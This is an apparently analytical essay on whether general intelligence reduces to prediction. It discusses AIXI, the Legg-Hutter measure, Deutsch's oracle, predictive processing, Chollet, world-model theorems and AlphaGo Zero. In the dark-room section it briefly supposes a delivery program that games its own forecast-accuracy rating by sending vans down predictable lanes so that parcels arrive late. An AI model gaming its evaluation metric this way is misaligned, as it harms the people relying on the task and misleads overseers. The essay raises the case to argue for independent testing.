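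Legg's last theorem shows that beyond a complexity of around 1,000 bits, no consistent system of axioms can prove that a particular program learns every sequence up to that complexity, even though such programs exist. A self-improving system that adopted a new predictor only after proving this could not improve its predictor past that point. Legg concludes that very general predictors will have to be developed mainly by experiment.

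### From predicting to acting

AIXI adds actions and rewards. At each step $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and receives $x_k$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_k$. It chooses the action by

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(x_{k:m}\mid h, a_{k:m}),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $m$ is the last step it plans for. The factor $\xi$ is Solomonoff's predictor, extended to give the probability of what will follow from a series of actions. Each sum averages over what might happen at one step, and each max assumes that the agent will then take the best action available. Everything in the formula except $\xi$ and the reward is planning.

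Hutter assumes that AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it can plan no matter how much computation that takes. In any real system, planning can take more computation than prediction. With ten possible actions and ten possible results at each step, looking twenty steps ahead means comparing $10^{40}$ possible futures, so a system could have a perfect $\xi$ and still lack the computing power to plan with it.

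Acting also makes learning harder. A six-digit combination lock has a million combinations, and about 20 bits are enough to specify one. Someone who watches the owner open the lock once can predict tomorrow's combination, while someone who has to find it alone may fail 999,999 times. Before each attempt, this second person can correctly predict that it will almost certainly fail, but that doesn't help them find the combination. Hutter uses an example of this kind to show that Solomonoff's bound on a predictor's errors has no useful equivalent for an agent. The predictor's errors grow in proportion to the number of bits, while the agent's double with each added bit.

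An agent's experience can also be too narrow. AIXI's predictions converge on the truth for the actions it takes, but Hutter notes that good choices also require accurate predictions for the alternatives. A van program that always uses the ring road can learn to predict travel times there perfectly and never find out that the bridge is faster.

For these reasons, AIXI is the best possible agent only in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains. Another agent may do better in a single environment. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent's first action sends it permanently to heaven or to hell, and it has no way to know beforehand which action leads where. AIXI may choose the action that leads to hell, while another agent reaches heaven by luck.

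AIXI cannot improve itself either. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment each have a workspace that the other cannot reach, so no action can change the agent's own code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they predict. But the original AIXI describes the end point of improvement, not how to reach it, so it bears more directly on the level version of the prediction claim than on the step version.

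### Measuring intelligence by reward

Legg and Hutter turned the theory into a definition. They surveyed what psychologists and AI researchers mean by intelligence and condensed it to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

$E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ makes simpler environments count for more, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it earns almost no reward outside one fairly complex environment. AIXI has the highest possible score.

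The formula measures how much reward an agent gets and has no separate term for prediction. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment in which the reward is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does. No agent is likely to predict what it will see there, but every agent gets the maximum reward. They also compare two simple agents that keep the same kind of table, recording which rewards have followed which actions. One picks the action with the highest estimated next reward, while the other picks the action with the highest estimated total over the next two rewards. On a playground slide, where resting earns a little and climbing earns nothing, the first agent nearly always rests. The second climbs, because it slides down on the next turn and earns sixteen times the reward for one turn of rest.

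The second agent is more intelligent by this measure, yet it can use exactly the same statistics as the first. This counts against the step version. A defender could answer that only the second agent predicts two steps ahead. But the first agent's table already contains the information needed for that prediction, and the improvement comes from using it.

This definition depends only on behaviour, so an agent could in principle score highly by looking up every action in a gigantic table, without calculating any probabilities. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they do not care how the agent works inside. Such a table seems to refute even the level version, but it would be impossibly large, and there are proofs that sufficiently capable agents must contain a model of their world, in the sense that someone could extract one from their behaviour.

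The choice of weights is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Complexity also depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-symbol instruction for chess, chess would be a very simple environment, and Deep Blue would rank higher. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can reorder agents and that nobody has found an elegant solution. Since $K$ is not computable, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

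### Two doors

A much smaller environment shows that agents that predict more accurately don't always get more reward. An agent can open one of two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the right door gives the same reward with probability 0.2. The table compares five agents by their expected Brier score, averaged over the two doors, and by their average reward. The first agent picks a door at random, and the others open whichever door they predict is more likely to give the reward.

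| Estimates for left and right | Choice | Brier score (lower is better) | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | Random | 0.125 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | Left | 0.125 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | Left | 0.215 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | Right | 0.285 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | Left | 0.375 | 0.90 |

The first agent predicts perfectly but earns less than an agent whose estimates are 0.6 and 0.5. If that agent corrected its estimates to 0.9 and 0.2, it would earn the same, because it would open the same door. The agent in the last row has the worst predictions but earns as much as any other. Better prediction changes the result only when it changes the choice, and an agent choosing between two doors only has to rank them correctly.

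Chen (2026) makes a similar point in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. Two people both expect rain, but only one brings an umbrella. If intelligence were only prediction, they would be equally intelligent, and a weather forecasting system would be intelligent too. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction.

The two-door example makes accuracy look less important than it usually is, because it contains only one choice. Suppose that on each round someone offers the agent a sure payment instead of the left door, and that the payment is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent that puts the door's chance of paying at 0.6 will accept an offer of 0.7 and lose 0.2 on average, since the door is worth 0.9. If $p$ is the true probability and $b$ is the agent's estimate, its average loss per round is

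$$\int_b^p (p-s)\,ds = \frac{(p-b)^2}{2},$$

which is 0.045 here. This is exactly half of what the agent's error adds to its expected Brier score. An agent that faces only one choice can get by with a crude estimate, but across a full range of offers every error in the estimate costs it something. This is a good reason to expect the level version to hold for agents that do well in a wide range of environments, even though many single improvements leave prediction as it was.

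### Deutsch's oracle

In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch argues against instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is only a tool for predicting the results of experiments. He imagines that an alien scientist gives humanity an oracle, a device that can predict the outcome of any possible experiment but offers no explanations. If instrumentalism were right, people would have no further use for theories, except as entertainment.

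Deutsch argues that people with such an oracle would need theories as much as ever. Someone who wants to build a spaceship can describe a design to the oracle and learn that it will explode on takeoff, but the oracle will not supply the design or a way to prevent the explosion. To improve the design, people would have to understand how the ship was supposed to work. The oracle would save them the expense of test flights and particle accelerators, so in Deutsch's view it would replace experiments but not theories. He adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, because it gives the result of any experiment people manage to carry out, without an explanation.

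Deutsch concedes that for a few purposes, like weather forecasting, people might be almost as happy with a perfect oracle as with a theory. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can ask the oracle about both options. A spaceship engineer has more options than anyone could list, and most of the engineer's work is thinking of a design worth asking about.

An obvious reply is that a machine could find the designs by brute force. It could list every possible spaceship, ask the oracle about each and build the one that flies best, without needing any explanation. AIXI works more or less this way, with $\xi$ as an imperfect oracle and the rest of the formula as the search. Hutter remarks that when an agent knows a deterministic environment completely and has a finite number of possible behaviours, it can find the best one by checking them all.

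The list is too long to go through. A design with 100 yes-or-no choices has $2^{100}$ variants, or about $10^{30}$. Asking about all of them at a billion questions a second would take about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A real spaceship involves many more than 100 choices.

If each choice improved or worsened the ship independently of the others, the machine could change one at a time and keep the changes that helped, which would take about 100 questions instead of a search through the whole list. How well this works depends on whether a slightly better design is usually a small change away. If one variant flies and all the others explode in the same way, the machine has to try them one by one, as with a combination lock. Most engineering problems probably lie between these extremes, and explanations help by showing which changes are worth trying. Deutsch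 makes a related point about medicine. Nobody has tested whether a kilogram of grass cures the common cold, because no one has an explanation of how it could, and infinitely many other possible cures are untested for the same reason.

A cleverer use of the oracle is to ask it what people would do. "What design will these thousand engineers produce if they have ten years and a large budget?" is also a question about the outcome of an experiment. The answer would include a blueprint and, if someone asked for the engineers' notes, an explanation. Language models, which learn to predict what people write, are a rough practical version of this idea. Deutsch partly answers this by pointing out that someone has to describe the experiment to the oracle, and many experiments would be too complex to enter. An experiment involving a thousand engineers and everything they know would surely be one of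 them. But this only limits what someone can ask the oracle, and it doesn't show that prediction could never replace explanation.

Deutsch later questioned whether prediction without explanation is possible at all. In a footnote to a paper on testing theories, he argues that a testable theory must at least explain why a particular experiment would be a test, including which other factors could distort the result (Deutsch, 2016). The van company's bridge records are an example, because nobody can tell when the records are misleading without knowing why drivers took the bridge.

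Deutsch's oracle is consistent with Benthall's claim that prediction is part of intelligence, because Deutsch argues that prediction is not the whole of it. The oracle is a problem for the step version, though. Engineers who learned to propose better designs would get better spaceships from the same oracle, even though its predictions were perfect from the start and could not improve. The best defence of the step version is that an engineer who picks out a promising design is predicting that it will work before she consults the oracle. This is partly right, since a good hunch about which designs will fly reduces the number of questions she needs to ask. But if every useful way of choosing what to consider next counts as prediction, the claim that intelligence includes prediction is true by definition, and we can't use it to learn how hard intelligence is to improve.

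### The dark room

Some theories of the mind make prediction even more central than Benthall does. According to predictive processing, an influential account in neuroscience, the brain's main function is to predict its sensory input and reduce the errors in its predictions. According to a related theory, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to minimise surprise. If either theory is right, an improvement in any other ability would also have to be an improvement in prediction.

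A standard objection is that a creature with this aim should find a dark room and stay there. Nothing happens in a dark room, so it is easy to predict. *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that "there's more to life than that".

Friston, Thornton and Clark replied to the objection in 2012, and *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* restates the answer. Surprise depends on the animal's model of the world, which includes expectations from evolution, such as being fed and warm. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1% to sitting in a dark room and spreads the remaining 99.9% evenly over 100 outdoor sights. The surprise of a state with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$, or about 10 bits for the dark room and 6.6 bits for each outdoor sight. The animal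 minimises surprise by going outside, even though it can't predict which of the 100 sights it will see.

This answers the objection, but by changing what prediction means. In the ordinary sense, the animal predicts better in the dark, where it can be nearly certain of what comes next. Its "expectation" of being outdoors works as a goal, because when the facts don't match it, the animal moves instead of revising the expectation. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* explicitly relies on preferences to answer the dark-room problem, and its analysis gives different results for agents with and without them. It also gives the example of a bat, which might expect to spend long periods in a dark room. So even here something has to set the agent's aims, as the reward does for AIXI.

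The dark room also matters for self-improvement. A program that routes delivery vans and rates itself by the accuracy of its traffic forecasts could raise its rating by sending every van down empty country lanes, where traffic is easy to predict, even though the parcels would arrive late. To find out whether a system has become better at predicting, someone has to test it on the same questions before and after the change, and the system must not be able to choose those questions.

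### Learning quickly

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to defining intelligence by performance of any kind. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from what it had seen. Skill is "merely the output of the process of intelligence". *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the definition as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them. If two programs start with equal knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after 100 games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent.

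Legg and Hutter partly agree. They leave computational efficiency out of their measure because, they argue, nobody would call a rat more intelligent than a human if it matched human abilities with a smaller brain. But their measure gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from data, since a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning.

When the skill being learned is prediction, learning efficiently means predicting well from little data. Suppose two programs learn to forecast jams on the bridge and end up equally accurate, one after ten days and the other after 300. They tie if scoring starts after a year, but the faster learner has the better Brier score if scoring starts on the first day. Solomonoff's bound also counts errors from the first bit onwards, so it describes how efficiently his predictor learns.

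Other skills correspond less closely to prediction. After five minutes with a Rubik's cube, anyone can predict exactly what a given turn will do, but most people need days or weeks to learn to solve it. Part of what they learn may be a kind of prediction, such as a sense of how far a position is from the solution. They also memorise sequences of turns that they can carry out without estimating anything. So learning skills efficiently probably includes prediction in most cases, as the prediction claim requires, but it involves more than prediction.

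Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one, and it has problems. Chen points out that one student may learn fast and then slow down while another starts slowly and overtakes, so which student is "more efficient" depends on when they are compared. Chollet's abstract-puzzle test, ARC-AGI, is meant to be easy for humans and hard to pass by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure skill at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

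Chollet's definition also means that two of Benthall's four ways to predict better do not make a system more intelligent. These are a better starting prior and more data, which is the only one of the four without a limit. If the van program receives ten more years of traffic records, it will probably predict better, but by Chollet's definition it will be no more intelligent, because it has only had more experience. A system that became more skilled this way could still become as powerful as Bostrom feared, since its power over the world depends on its skills, however it acquired them.

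## A theorem that capable agents must have learned to predict

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of long tasks, someone who observes only its choices can work out how likely each of its actions is to lead to each result. This holds however the agent works inside, so it also holds for Legg and Hutter's gigantic lookup table, which calculates no probabilities. The table therefore doesn't refute the level version of the prediction claim, though it seemed to refute even that.

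### Depth and failure rate

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, such as "van at the depot" or "van in a jam on the bridge". At each step the agent sees the current state and picks an action. Each action in each state has a fixed probability, called a transition probability, of leading to any given next state. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of all the transition probabilities. The term is often used more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists uses that range from learned simulators to models that generate video.

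The agent is given a goal rather than a reward to maximise. A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action there. The number of sub-goals in the series is the goal's depth. A goal may also offer a choice between several series. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare the chance that the repair works with the chance of finding an engineer.

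The failure rate, $\delta$, compares the agent with the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal with probability 40%, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 36%. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard on every goal up to some depth $n$, but assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

### One query

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the van starts at its garage, where it can turn left or right. When it later reaches the depot, turning left takes it onto the bridge, where the true chance of a jam is 30%. Someone gives the program a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can turn left out of the garage, then cross the bridge from the depot ten times and encounter at most two jams, or it can turn right out of the garage, then cross ten times and encounter more than two.

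The turn out of the garage doesn't affect the traffic. It only commits the program to one of the two bets. Nothing the program does afterwards can change the number of jams it meets in ten crossings, so the first turn is the only choice that matters. The questioner then repeats the query with other numbers in place of two.

| Number in the query | Chance of at most that many jams | Chance of more | Better first turn |
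|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left when the number reaches three. This means three is the median number of jams in ten crossings, which puts the chance of a jam between about 26% and 35%. With 100 crossings, a perfect agent would switch at 30, and the range would narrow to between 29.6% and 30.6%.

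An imperfect agent's choices give a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, the program may take the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could switch at two, three or four, so the questioner's estimate could be 20%, 30% or 40%. It could not switch at one, because a 15% chance is less than half of 85%.

The questioner recovers the whole world model by repeating this for every state, action and result. The procedure needs only the agent's policy, the complete rule that determines its action for any history and goal.

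### How accurate the model must be

Theorem 1 limits the difference between the recovered probability, $\hat{p}$, and the true one, $p$:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each crossing in the example consists of two sub-goals: turning left at the depot, then meeting or avoiding a jam. The first turn adds one more, so ten crossings make a goal of depth 21. The next table gives the largest possible error for a transition with a true probability of 0.5.

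| Depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

At depth 11, an observer learns very little from the theorem, since the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74 even with the lower failure rate. At depth 1,001, even an agent that is only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible agent must have a fairly accurate model, because a wrong bet on a long series almost never succeeds. In 500 crossings with a 50% chance of a jam, the van will meet between 228 and 272 jams about 95% of the time. A program that bet on more than 285 would win less than once in a thousand attempts, far below a tenth of the best possible rate.

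The theorem does not guarantee that agents have learned to predict rare events. For a transition with a true probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 1,001 and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent can therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues expect agents with limited horizons to learn sparse models that cover the more common transitions.

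### Goals that end after one step

Richens and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that an agent whose goals all end after its first action need not have learned a world model. It only has to know which action is most likely to achieve the goal immediately. If the van has one trip on which to avoid a jam, the program will choose the bridge whether the chances of a jam are 10% there and 20% on the ring road, or 80% and 90%. As in the two-door example, a correct ranking is enough, and that ranking doesn't limit what either probability could be.

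The general proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are, so even optimal choices cannot reveal them.

Theorem 2 applies to goals that the agent either achieves or misses. If someone offered the program a choice between a sure payment and a prize for a clear crossing, and varied the payment, the amount at which the program switched would reveal its estimate, even in a one-step task. Longer goals can reveal the estimate without payments, because the questioner can make the program choose between two series of events according to which is more likely. The level version of the prediction claim therefore depends on the kind of task. High ability at pass-or-fail tasks requires accurate probabilities when the tasks are long, but not when they end after one step.

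### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. The researchers then offered the agents a simpler kind of bet, between a run of one result and a run of the other, such as two jams in a row or five clear crossings in a row.

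All of this was outside the theorem's assumptions. At every depth and amount of training, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their true failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered models were still quite accurate. This table gives their average error over all transitions.

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
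| 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.106 | 0.104 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Longer queries helped up to a depth of about 100 and hardly at all after that, presumably because a questioner cannot recover more than the agent has learned. More training helped throughout. The researchers also measured how deep the goals could get before an agent's average failure rate rose above 4%. The average error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, as does the bound in Theorem 1.

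The agents in this experiment planned with explicit world models, which the recovery procedure could not access. The results therefore show that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, even when the agent is far from reliable. They do not test whether an agent built without a model would learn one.

### Better planning with the same model

The theorem supports the level version of the prediction claim, but only for predictions about the effects of the agent's own actions. The paper's abstract goes further, stating that an increase in performance "requires learning increasingly accurate world models". Taken literally, this is the step version, which the theorem does not establish. Better performance lowers the maximum error the theorem allows, but the agent's actual error need not fall if it is already below the new maximum.

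Suppose the van program estimates every transition probability exactly and makes the right choice in every query about jams. Its failure rate is still 0.5 because it compares too few routes for some complicated delivery goals. A faster search lowers the failure rate to 0.1. At depth 101, the bound on its error for a fifty-fifty transition falls from 0.1 to 0.075, but the actual error is zero both before and after the change.

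Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough to find a good policy for any well-defined goal, without further experience. A system with such a model could master one task after another by planning alone.

The theorem gives Benthall more support on where improvement must stop. Suppose a program plans perfectly but puts the probability of a fifty-fifty transition at 0.55. Rearranging the bound shows that it cannot keep its failure rate at 0.1 on all goals once they go deeper than about 223. If its estimate were off by only 0.01, the limit would be about 5,600. The bound is loose, so the true limits may be much lower, but a system that cannot improve its predictions eventually reaches a depth that planning alone cannot get it past.

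How fast the limit rises depends on how the system learns. If it estimates probabilities by counting, it needs 25 times as many observations to be five times as accurate. On this calculation, that raises the limit on depth by a factor of 25, so depth grows only in proportion to data. Richens and colleagues argue similarly, though only in words, that in domains that are hard to model, an agent will have to learn partly by interacting with the environment, at whatever speed the environment allows. A system that understands how traffic works could do better than counting, since it could use data from one bridge to predict jams on another.

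The theorem also leaves open whether an agent uses its model, and Richens and colleagues do not claim that it does, or that it knows anything about its environment in a deeper sense. The gigantic lookup table never plans, but a questioner could still recover the transition probabilities from its entries.

A sceptic could also object to the range of goals. A program might be excellent at deliveries but very bad at betting on the number of jams in 100 crossings. The theorem would not apply to such a program, which might have learned only the predictions that affect its routes. Richens and colleagues reply in part that the proof uses only about $n$ of the possible goals for each transition, and that other sets of simple tasks would probably work as well.

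### Simpler goals, random choices and hidden states

Each of those goals is complicated, however. The query about ten crossings allows 1,024 series, one for every order of jams and clear crossings. Cifuentes (2026) proved in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that goals with only two series are enough.

These goals resemble the bets in the experiment. With a 30% chance of a jam, a perfect agent will prefer three clear crossings in a row (a 34% chance) to a single jam, but a single jam to four clear crossings in a row (24%). From those two choices alone, we can infer that the chance of a jam is between 27.6% and 31.8%, a narrower range than the one from the query about ten crossings. For agents with a failure rate below 0.5, the error in Cifuentes's estimate shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$. This weakens the sceptic's objection because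 the result applies to much less general agents, but they still have to be good at an unusual kind of bet.

Cifuentes also dealt with two restrictions in the original theorem. One was that Richens and colleagues assumed an agent always does the same thing in the same situation, while many real systems choose partly at random. A program that tosses a coin at the garage will pick the better bet half the time, so it is always at least half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, even if it knows nothing about the bridge. An agent can therefore achieve a failure rate of 0.5 by chance alone. Below that rate, Cifuentes also recovers a world model from random agents, with a somewhat larger possible error. For a fifty-fifty transition at depth 1,001 and a failure rate of 0.1, the maximum error is 0.032 instead of 0.024.

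The other restriction was that the agent can see the state of its environment. Cifuentes showed that the result holds without this, even if all states look identical to the agent. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. After the first turn, the van can drive at random and will eventually cross the bridge ten times. The program only has to pick the better bet before setting off.

The result depends on judging success by the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could perform perfectly without knowing any probabilities. Cifuentes also suggests that the theorem might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success, which is an important gap because most real tasks have deadlines.

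### Agents that are good only in places

The theorem puts the tightest limits on agents that do well at very deep goals, but these agents are also the least likely to exist. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) considered deterministic agents that choose actions using only the current state and goal. They proved that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it fails at a higher rate on some deep enough goal. Small shortfalls can compound. If an agent is 1% less likely than the best possible agent to complete a task, it is less than a tenth as likely to achieve a goal that requires completing that task 230 times in a row.

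This makes the assumption in Richens and colleagues' theorem look unrealistic for large $n$, where a single bad goal is enough to break it. It does not show that the assumption can never hold, because the theorem's agents may use their whole history.

Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent one transition at a time. For the bridge, the questioner would ask whether the program prefers to bet on exactly two jams in ten crossings or exactly three, then exactly three or exactly four, and so on. A transition passes if the true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. The recovered probability for such a transition is then accurate to within

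$$\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left(\frac{1}{2(n+1)} + \delta\,p(1-p)\right),$$

where the agent only has to keep to the failure rate $\delta$ on the bets about that transition. When $\delta$ is very small, this is much tighter than Theorem 1 at moderate depths. But for a fifty-fifty transition and a failure rate of 0.1, it never falls below 0.031, while the bound in Theorem 1 has already reached 0.024 at depth 1,001.

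To run the test, the questioner must already know the true probability, for example from a simulator or past records. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the average error was much lower for transitions that passed than for the rest. Part of this difference comes from the test's design, because the test rejects any transition whose true probability conflicts with the agent's choices.

In a maze with 625 cells, the researchers put a key and a door where transitions had passed the test, and a pen and some paper where they had failed. The agent regularly fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal path. When given the task of fetching the pen and writing on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. It needed an accurate model of only the parts of the maze that its task depended on. For the level version, this suggests that "a domain" can be very small, and that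 a system can be highly capable in one part of its environment while predicting badly in a nearby part.

A failed test does not show what went wrong. A van program that keeps avoiding the bridge may overestimate the chance of a jam, or it may estimate the chance correctly and plan badly. Lu and colleagues proved that when an agent performs poorly on a set of goals, it is possible to construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. They make no claims about transitions that fail the test. For the same reason, when a system stops improving, an observer cannot tell from its choices alone whether prediction or planning is limiting it.

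### Brooks and the good regulator

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from agents that sense and react without learning any explicit representation of their surroundings. Richens and colleagues grant that the success of agents without explicit models largely supports this view, but conclude from their theorem that there is no "model-free path" to general agents.

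The two positions conflict less than this suggests, because Brooks objected to explicit representations and the theorem does not require any. A robot with no internal map or simulator may still have a policy from which someone could recover the transition probabilities. Theorem 2 even partly supports Brooks, since many of a reactive robot's goals, such as steering away from a wall, end almost at once.

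In many longer tasks, an agent can also look instead of predicting. A van program with a live camera on the bridge doesn't need to estimate the chance of a jam if the van can wait until the turn-off to decide. The theorem's queries rule this out because they require the program to commit before it sees any traffic. How much a capable agent has to predict therefore depends on how often it must commit before it can look. A self-improving system may have no way to see the effects of some changes to its own design before it commits to them.

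The idea that a controller must contain a model is older than the theorem. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to Richens and colleagues, it proves much less than the title claims. They say it shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy (one with no randomness), which Conant and Ashby interpret as a model. But that policy may be to take the same action in every state. If the van company wants delivery times to vary as little as possible, it can send every van by the ring road, which always takes 35 minutes. This regulates delivery times perfectly, but nobody could learn anything about the traffic on the bridge from the policy.

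Theorems in decision theory, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's, also derive beliefs from behaviour. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility according to some set of probabilities. But those probabilities may be wrong. Richens and colleagues note that an observer might even be able to assign beliefs and desires to an agent that acts completely at random. Their own theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds, whereas Savage's assumes only that it is consistent. If an agent is instead nearly optimal according to its own world model, the same queries recover that model, whether or not it is accurate.

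### Predicting and knowing causes

Even a perfect set of transition probabilities leaves out some things an agent might need to know. Suppose a warning sign stands beside the bridge, and the program observes both the sign and the traffic every morning.

| | Slow traffic | Clear traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Sign on | 27% | 3% |
| Sign off | 3% | 67% |

This pattern could arise because a sensor switches the sign on when traffic is slow, or because drivers slow down when they see the sign. The program can plan its deliveries perfectly without knowing which is true, since the table gives it every probability it needs. Then the city switches all its signs off. If slow traffic caused the sign to light up, traffic will still be slow on 30% of mornings. If the sign caused the slow traffic, that figure will drop to about 4%, the same as it was on mornings when the sign was off.

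Transition probabilities contain some causal knowledge, because they describe what follows when the agent acts, but they don't determine how two features of the same state affect each other. Richens and Everitt (2024) had proved that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment. Richens and colleagues combine the two results and conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Benthall's prediction claim is about predicting better within a domain, so a system could satisfy it completely in one city without knowing what would happen if the city changed its signs.

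## AlphaGo Zero, chess engines and the predictions that improve with play

Richens and colleagues' theorem describes agents that have finished learning. To test the step version of the prediction claim, we need a system that was measured on both its actions and its predictions as it improved. DeepMind (2017) announced such a system, AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its developers recorded its predictions in unusual detail.

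### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to look ahead. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe it, the program runs 1,600 simulations before each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play, and at every position $s$ it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

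$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and $Q$ is the average of the network's estimates for the positions those simulations reached. The constant $c$ controls how much the search explores. The search at first mostly tries moves with a high $P$, and later concentrates on moves with a high $Q$.

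Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 20%. The search starts with A, finds a strong reply for the opponent, and spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on B. It then recommends B with a probability of 75%. The network learns from this result, and also from who eventually wins the game, by reducing

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and $v$ is the network's prediction of $z$. A $v$ of 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning, and the first term, $(z-v)^2$, is four times the Brier score of that probability. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities, $p$, match those of the search, $\pi$. The third keeps the network's parameters, $\theta$, from growing too large.

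Every round of training in this loop directly aims to improve the network's predictions. The network learns to predict what the search will recommend and who will win. As it improves, the search gets stronger and produces better games to learn from. Training ran for about three days without human intervention, over 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

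The loop also tested playing strength. Each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong version would pass by luck about one time in fifty. Researchers have since applied the same principle to self-modifying coding agents, keeping changes that pass a trial.

AlphaGo Zero is an exception to Benthall's argument that a system must interact with the world to collect data. It produced all its own data, because the rules of Go are enough to simulate the game perfectly. It did need a lot of hardware, since playing its 4.9 million games one after another would have taken more than 12 years if the average game lasted 200 moves. A van program can't generate traffic records this way, because nobody knows the rules that determine how traffic behaves. AlphaGo Zero's self-improvement changed only the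 network's parameters. People wrote the learning algorithm and tuned the search settings with the help of an earlier training run.

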